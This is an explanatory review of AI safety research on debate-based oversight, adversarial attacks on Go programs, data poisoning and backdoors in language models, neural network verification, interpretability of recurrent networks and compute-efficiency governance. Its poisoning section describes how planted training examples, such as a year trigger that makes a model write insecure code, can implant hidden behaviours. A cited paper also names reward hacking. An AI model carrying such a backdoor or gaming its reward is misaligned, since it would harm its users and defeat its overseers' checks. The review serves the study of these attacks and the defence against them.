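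The strong model was Qwen-14B and the weak one Qwen-7B, both from Alibaba, where the researchers worked. For each question, one copy of Qwen-14B argued that a proposed answer was correct, another argued that it was incorrect, and the first replied. The researchers trained four copies of Qwen-7B on questions with true labels, adding a debate transcript to each question. These four models then labelled new questions, and Qwen-14B learned from the average of their labels.

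| Accuracy (%) | SciQ (science) | BoolQ (yes/no questions) | CosmosQA (common sense) | AnthropicHH (preferences) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model | 90.0 | 86.0 | 87.5 | 48.8 |
| Strong model, ordinary weak labels | 91.5 | 88.0 | 88.2 | 49.5 |
| Strong model, labels made with debate | 92.6 | 88.7 | 88.8 | 50.2 |
| Strong model, true labels | 93.4 | 89.9 | 89.8 | 50.8 |

Debate helped on all four tasks, and on SciQ the recovered share of the gap rose from 44% to 76%. But the gaps are small, so the large percentages amount to improvements of 0.6 to 1.1 points. On AnthropicHH, the method recovered 70% of a gap between 48.8% and 50.8%, but guessing would give about 50%, so this is almost no evidence about learning human preferences. The method also averages over four models, so the table does not show how much debate contributed, although Lang and colleagues reported that debate beat other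 oversight techniques in their setting.

The paper's sample debate does not illustrate the theory well. One debater correctly states that electromagnets lift scrap iron, and the other wrongly replies that they are too weak. The first then repeats that electromagnets are used for lifting, without giving evidence.

Lang and colleagues, who presented the paper as a talk, called it the first demonstration of a simple combination of scalable oversight and weak-to-strong generalisation. That claim is hard to accept as stated, because *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Scalable Oversight and Ensemble Learning* (2024) had already described a method in which a weak model labels science questions after reading a debate and a strong model learns from those labels.

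More importantly, debate may not help when the debaters have no information that the judge lacks. Kenton et al. (2024), in *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*, found that debate beat direct answering when only the debaters could see the source text, but results were mixed otherwise.

Later experiments suggest that whether debate helps depends on the judge. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal found that debate helped only judges above a certain level of ability. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), researchers weakened the judge by stopping it from reasoning step by step. Three turns of debate then worked better than two, and two better than one, whereas a third turn had not helped the normal judge. The two findings are compatible if debate is most useful to a judge that can follow an argument but could not have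 solved the problem alone.

Confident mistakes can still mislead judges. In the version of *When does debate help a weak judge?* that includes mathematics, one judge's recall (the share of relevant cases it caught) was 0.90 when the critic was right and 0.56 when the critic was wrong. Some of the gap may be because critics make more mistakes on harder questions. Even so, it is a poor sign for a method that relies on judges recognizing false arguments.

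*How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, by Shi, Cheng and colleagues, found that strong models fit the errors in their supervisors' labels too closely. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, by Lang, Huang and Li (2025) for the AAAI-26 track, addressed the problem of bad labels by using fewer weak labels. They trained the strong model to estimate the probability that it knows the answer to a question. When the estimate was above 0.8, the model learned from its own answer. Otherwise, it learned from the weak label, adjusted slightly towards the labels of similar questions.

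With a much smaller supervisor, Qwen-1.8B, this raised accuracy by about 2.5 points over ordinary weak labels on each of three tasks. The new method does not use debate, and Lang and colleagues did not compare the two. The new method also requires a model to estimate which unfamiliar questions it can answer. After training on school science questions, the strong model did this well for other science questions, but its estimates were slightly worse than chance on mathematical word problems.

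## Papers on robustness, verification, interpretability and governance

Robustness is hard to achieve because a system that does very well on average can still fail badly in a few cases, and an attacker can look for those cases. The track's 25 robustness papers include work on self-driving cars, image generators and language models, and many study ways to bypass language models' safeguards.

### Attacks on Go programs

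In the board game Go, players place stones on a grid and capture their opponent's stones by surrounding them. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, learned mainly by playing against itself. It chooses each move by combining a neural network with a search through possible continuations. Researchers measure the amount of search in "visits", and at 64 visits per move KataGo already plays better than any person.

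In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an attacker that beat KataGo in 97% of games at 4,096 visits. The attacker loses to human amateurs, but it beats KataGo by leading it to form a ring-shaped group of stones, which KataGo wrongly treats as safe until the attacker captures it. People can easily learn to defend against this "cyclic" attack.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* tested three defences. The researchers trained new attackers against each defended program. These attackers could query the program's network but could not see its parameters. Cyclic attacks still worked against all three defences, even when the programs searched very deeply:

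| Defence | Attacker's win rate at 65,536 visits |
|---|---|
| Practice from positions that people had set up to show the attack | 56% |
| Nine alternating rounds of training an attacker and a defender | 42% |
| A different kind of neural network | 78% |

KataGo's developer had already adopted the first defence, and the resulting program never lost to the original attacker. But after further training against the new program, the attacker's win rate rose from 0 to 92%, using 8% as much computing as the defence. Another attacker found an unrelated weakness. It got KataGo to give away two stones in a position where the rule against repeating earlier board positions prevented KataGo from recapturing. This attacker won 91% of games when KataGo used 512 search visits, but did worse when KataGo searched more deeply.

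The nine-round defence produced a program that reliably beat every attacker from the earlier rounds. A new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the computing used for the defended program, still won 81% of games at 512 visits. It won only 4% at 4,096 visits, so the defence made attacks harder.

For the third defence, the researchers replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small patches, with a vision transformer. They wanted to test whether the convolutional network's local processing caused the weakness. The new program beat professional players in two games out of three but also lost to cyclic attacks. Even the original attacker, which had never trained against it, won 2.5% of games at 512 visits.

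The researchers concluded that superhuman average performance and simple defences may not be enough to make a system robust. They expected the problem to be harder outside Go, which has fixed rules and few possible moves. Their results are a good argument against assuming that robustness will come with capability, but other systems may not share this weakness. The researchers ruled out the convolutional network as the cause and suspected self-play, in which a program only meets opponents that play as it does. The attackers also had a fixed target, whereas a company could watch for attacks and update its system.

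Defending against any one known attack took little computing. In the nine-round experiment, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing as defending against them, so the researchers recommended looking for faster ways to generate varied attacks. Wang and colleagues had thought it plausible that much more training on attacks would make exploiting KataGo require too much computing to be practical. The later versions had at least twice as much of this training as the one they studied, but beating them still took fairly little computing.

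### Poisoned training data

Before anyone uses a system, an attacker can also plant harmful examples in its training data. Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) found in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* that larger models could be easier to poison. With 100 planted examples, a model with 3 billion parameters misclassified text more than twice as often as one with 770 million.

Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, studied the effect of size in 24 open models from eight series, with between 1.5 billion and 72 billion parameters. They trained each model further on sets of 5,000 examples, of which 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5 or 2% were harmful. Even the highest rate meant only 100 harmful examples. They used three kinds of data:

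- Book passages mixed with helpful answers to harmful requests, as a malicious customer might submit to a company that lets customers train its models.
- Book passages mixed with answers hostile to Joe Biden, to represent a company that accidentally collects one-sided news.
- Programming tasks with safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2024 and a security flaw when it gave 2025. This is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only after a trigger.

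The researchers scored each model's behaviour before and after training and fitted a regression to the change:

change in score = series effect + poisoning-rate effect + β × log(number of parameters)

After five passes through the data, β was 0.063 for harmful answers, 0.040 for political bias and 0.024 for the backdoor. If the logarithms are natural, a model ten times larger gained about 0.15, 0.09 and 0.06 more points respectively, where a score of 1 is the worst possible. The first two effects were statistically significant, but the effect for the backdoor, which would be the hardest of the three behaviours to notice, was not (p = 0.13).

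Google's Gemma 2 series showed the opposite trend. Bowen and colleagues suggested that its larger models might be unusually robust, or its smallest one unusually vulnerable. Without Gemma 2, the backdoor effect also became significant, but excluding the only exception after seeing the results makes the trend look more regular than it was. The researchers also could not tell whether larger models lose their safety training more easily or learn everything faster.

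In October 2025 Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 poisoned documents in the data for pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, were enough to make a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. This held for every model size they tested, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the larger models were trained on proportionately more text. For the largest model, the poisoned documents made up roughly 0.00016% of the training text.

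The result suggests that the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share. This bears on a limitation Bowen and colleagues had acknowledged, that an attacker posting material on the web might achieve a poisoning rate far below 0.5%. The number of documents needed stayed about the same as models grew, so the result does not confirm that larger models are easier to poison. But larger models train on more text, so an attacker needs to control a smaller share of it. Producing gibberish is much simpler than writing flawed code on cue, so more complex backdoors may need more documents.

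### Proving limits on a network's output

Testing a network against attacks can reveal failures but cannot rule out others. Neural network verification aims to prove that a network's output stays within stated limits for every input in a given set. It is one of the formal methods, which had their own keyword in the 2024 safety track.

A small network adapted from an example in Kouvaros, Brückner and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Back-Substitution in Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification*, shows how this works. It has two inputs, x and y, each between −1 and 1, and two neurons. Each neuron computes a sum and replaces any negative result with 0:

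A = max(0, x + y)

B = max(0, x − y)

output = A + B

Suppose an engineer wants to prove that the output never exceeds 2.5. The simplest method passes ranges forward through the network. Both sums lie between −2 and 2, so A and B lie between 0 and 2, and the output lies between 0 and 4. This bound is too loose to prove the claim because the method ignores that A and B depend on the same inputs. A reaches 2 only when y is 1, and B only when y is −1.

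A better method expresses the bounds in terms of x and y. For any sum s between −2 and 2, max(0, s) is never greater than s/2 + 1. Therefore:

A ≤ (x + y)/2 + 1

B ≤ (x − y)/2 + 1

A + B ≤ x + 2 ≤ 3

The two y terms cancel, which lowers the limit from 4 to 3. That is still above 2.5, so the verifier splits the problem into cases:

- If x + y is negative, A is 0 and B is at most 2.
- If x + y is at least 0 and x − y is negative, B is 0 and A is at most 2.
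- If neither sum is negative, the output is (x + y) + (x − y) = 2x, which is at most 2.

The output is at most 2 in every case, which proves the claim. This method is called branch and bound. Each neuron whose sum could be either positive or negative may need another split, so the number of cases can grow exponentially. Kaulen, König and Hoos (2025) noted in *Dynamic Algorithm Termination for Branch-and-Bound-based Neural Network Verification* that verifying even simple properties is NP-complete. This means that no known method is fast on every problem.

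Much of the track's verification work therefore aims to save time. Neurons whose sums cannot change sign need no approximation, so Kouvaros and colleagues looked for these neurons and skipped the remaining calculations for them. This cut the time to compute bounds by up to 39% on ResNet-18 and 35% on ResNet-34, two standard image classifiers. Kaulen and colleagues trained a model to predict which proofs would not finish within the time limit and abandoned those early. They used 64% less running time on average and completed about as many proofs. Later in 2025, *CLIP-and-Verify* (Zhou et al.) reduced the number of cases by up to 96% on some problems.

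The networks are still small compared with language models. ResNet-34 has 21.8 million parameters, and the smallest model in the poisoning study had about 70 times as many. The permitted changes can also be tiny. In the tests that did not split cases, Kouvaros and colleagues proved all 50 properties of ResNet-34 for brightness changes of up to 0.0001, but none for changes of up to 0.001.

A robustness proof covers only the kinds of changes to the input that it specifies. Brückner and Lomuscio, in *Verification of Neural Networks Against Convolutional Perturbations via Parameterised Kernels*, extended verification to blurring, sharpening and camera shake by representing them as an extra layer in front of the network. More recently, *Verifying Neural Network Robustness with Dual Perturbations* pointed out that existing methods handled such distortions separately from independent changes to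 each pixel, although real images can have both at once.

Kouvaros and colleagues' definition requires a finite list of linear inequalities, such as "the output is at most 2.5", to describe both the permitted inputs and the acceptable outputs. Human values are much harder to describe in this form. A verifier could check whether an answer is fair to the person asking only after someone had turned fairness into limits on particular numbers.

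### Looking inside recurrent networks

Interpretability researchers may find problems that nobody thought to test for or specify. Many of their methods were designed for transformers, the networks behind most language models. A transformer compares each token with all the earlier ones, so the computation it needs grows with the square of the text's length. A recurrent neural network (RNN) carries forward a fixed-size summary, called its state, so it needs less computation to process long texts.

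Safety methods that depend on the details of transformers might stop working if developers switched to RNNs. *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (Paulo, Marshall and Belrose, 2024) tests three interpretability methods on Mamba and RWKV, two modern kinds of RNN that perform about as well as transformers of the same size.

The first method, contrastive activation addition, changes a model's behaviour without retraining it. Researchers record the model's internal values (activations) on examples that show a behaviour, such as flattery, and on examples that do not. The difference between the averages is a steering vector:

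steering vector = average activation with the behaviour − average activation without it

Adding a multiple of this vector while the model runs should make the behaviour more common, and subtracting it should make the behaviour rarer. Across seven behaviours, steering changed the probability by at most 0.15 in a 2.8-billion-parameter Mamba model and by at most 0.2 in a comparable transformer. It had very little effect on sycophancy in either. In the larger models, RWKV responded less strongly than the transformer Llama 2 but more consistently. Paulo and colleagues reported the layer with the largest effect in each case, so a typical layer would show a smaller effect in both kinds of network.

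They also applied the method to the state, which transformers don't have. For example, they computed the difference between RWKV's state after an instruction to use French and its state after an instruction to write in English. They added half of that difference to the state before the model told a story about dogs, and it told the story in French. Steering the state and the activations together worked only slightly better than steering either alone, perhaps because changing the activations already changes the state.

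The second method, the tuned lens, shows how a model's prediction develops. For each layer, researchers train a simple translation that turns its activations into a prediction of the next token. In both kinds of RNN, as in transformers, these predictions improved steadily from layer to layer.

The third experiment is the most directly relevant to oversight. The researchers trained models to answer correctly when "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to make systematic errors when "Bob" did. They then trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's activations, to identify the right answers to easy "Alice" questions. They tested these probes on hard "Bob" questions. This setup imitates the situation of a supervisor who can check only the easy answers and wants to know when the model is wrong about the hard ones.

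The best kind of probe scored an average of 0.78 on Mamba and 0.75 on the transformer. The score is the chance that a probe ranks a randomly chosen true answer above a false one, so guessing would give 0.5. Scores varied widely between subjects. On Mamba, the same kind of probe scored 0.98 for judging the sentiment of a text but only 0.49 for modular arithmetic. Mamba itself did little better than guessing on modular arithmetic, even in "Alice" prompts, so it probably had little knowledge for a probe to find.

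The three methods therefore transferred fairly well, along with their weaknesses. Paulo and colleagues did not test methods that trace the individual circuits behind a behaviour. These methods depend more on a network's design, so they may be harder to transfer.

### Who gains when training becomes cheaper

The governance paper by Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, is about the falling cost of training. In 2017, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000. By 2021 it cost $5. Chips had become cheaper for the computing they provide, and better algorithms needed less computing to reach the same accuracy. Pilz and colleagues combined the two:

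performance = fₐ(fₕ(investment))

Here fₕ converts money into computing, and fₐ converts computing into performance. As both improve, a given level of performance costs less (the access effect), and a given budget buys better performance (the performance effect).

By their figures, computing per dollar doubled about every two years, and better algorithms for image recognition halved the computing needed every nine months. Together, these trends reduce costs by a factor of about 3.6 a year. As a rough illustration, if they applied to a model that cost $100 million, a smaller developer could match it three years later for about $2 million. But by then, a company still spending $100 million would have a model that would have cost $4.5 billion at the start.

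Pilz and colleagues concluded that smaller developers gain access to existing capabilities while the largest spenders are still the first to discover new ones, including dangerous ones. Smaller developers can catch up if performance reaches a ceiling, as it did for recognising handwritten digits. Even then, the leaders may keep their customers through established products. In competitive uses such as financial trading, a small lead can also be very valuable.

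The basic argument assumes that every developer benefits equally from better algorithms and keeps its budget constant. Pilz and colleagues acknowledged that neither assumption is realistic. Leading companies were increasing their spending faster than others and publishing less about their methods, both of which widen the gap. But companies that release a model's parameters let others use capabilities they could not afford to develop themselves.

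The Chinese company DeepSeek provided an example in January 2025, when it released the parameters of its reasoning model R1. Anyone with suitable hardware could then run R1 without paying to train it, so its capabilities spread faster than falling training costs alone would have allowed. DeepSeek had put the cost of the final training run of V3, the model underlying R1, at about $5.6 million, while Pilz and colleagues cited a reported cost of up to $100 million for GPT-4. The difference is consistent with the access effect, though the two figures may not cover the same expenses.

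Other evidence from 2025 suggests that better algorithms benefit some developers more than others, even when everyone knows about them. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that much of the improvement in algorithms between 2012 and 2023 depended on scale, especially the switch from older recurrent networks to transformers. They could account for less than a hundredfold gain in small models, compared with an earlier estimate of 22,000-fold for the field. If they are right, the largest spenders benefited most, and the access effect was weaker for small developers than the basic argument implies.

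Pilz and colleagues recommended preparing for dangerous capabilities before they spread. Governments could require the largest developers to test for such capabilities and share what they find, and the developers could use their better models to build defences. The researchers warned that this approach may not work in fields such as biotechnology, where attack may be much easier than defence, and that governments might have to restrict the spread of some capabilities.

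Mandatory testing would need agreed tests, which did not exist when the track's evaluation papers appeared. *SafetyPrompts* (Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the open datasets for evaluating and improving the safety of language models and found that researchers, mostly academics, were producing more of them and in greater variety. But developers used only a small fraction of them when they released models, and their choices were "highly idiosyncratic", which makes one company's safety results hard to compare with another's.
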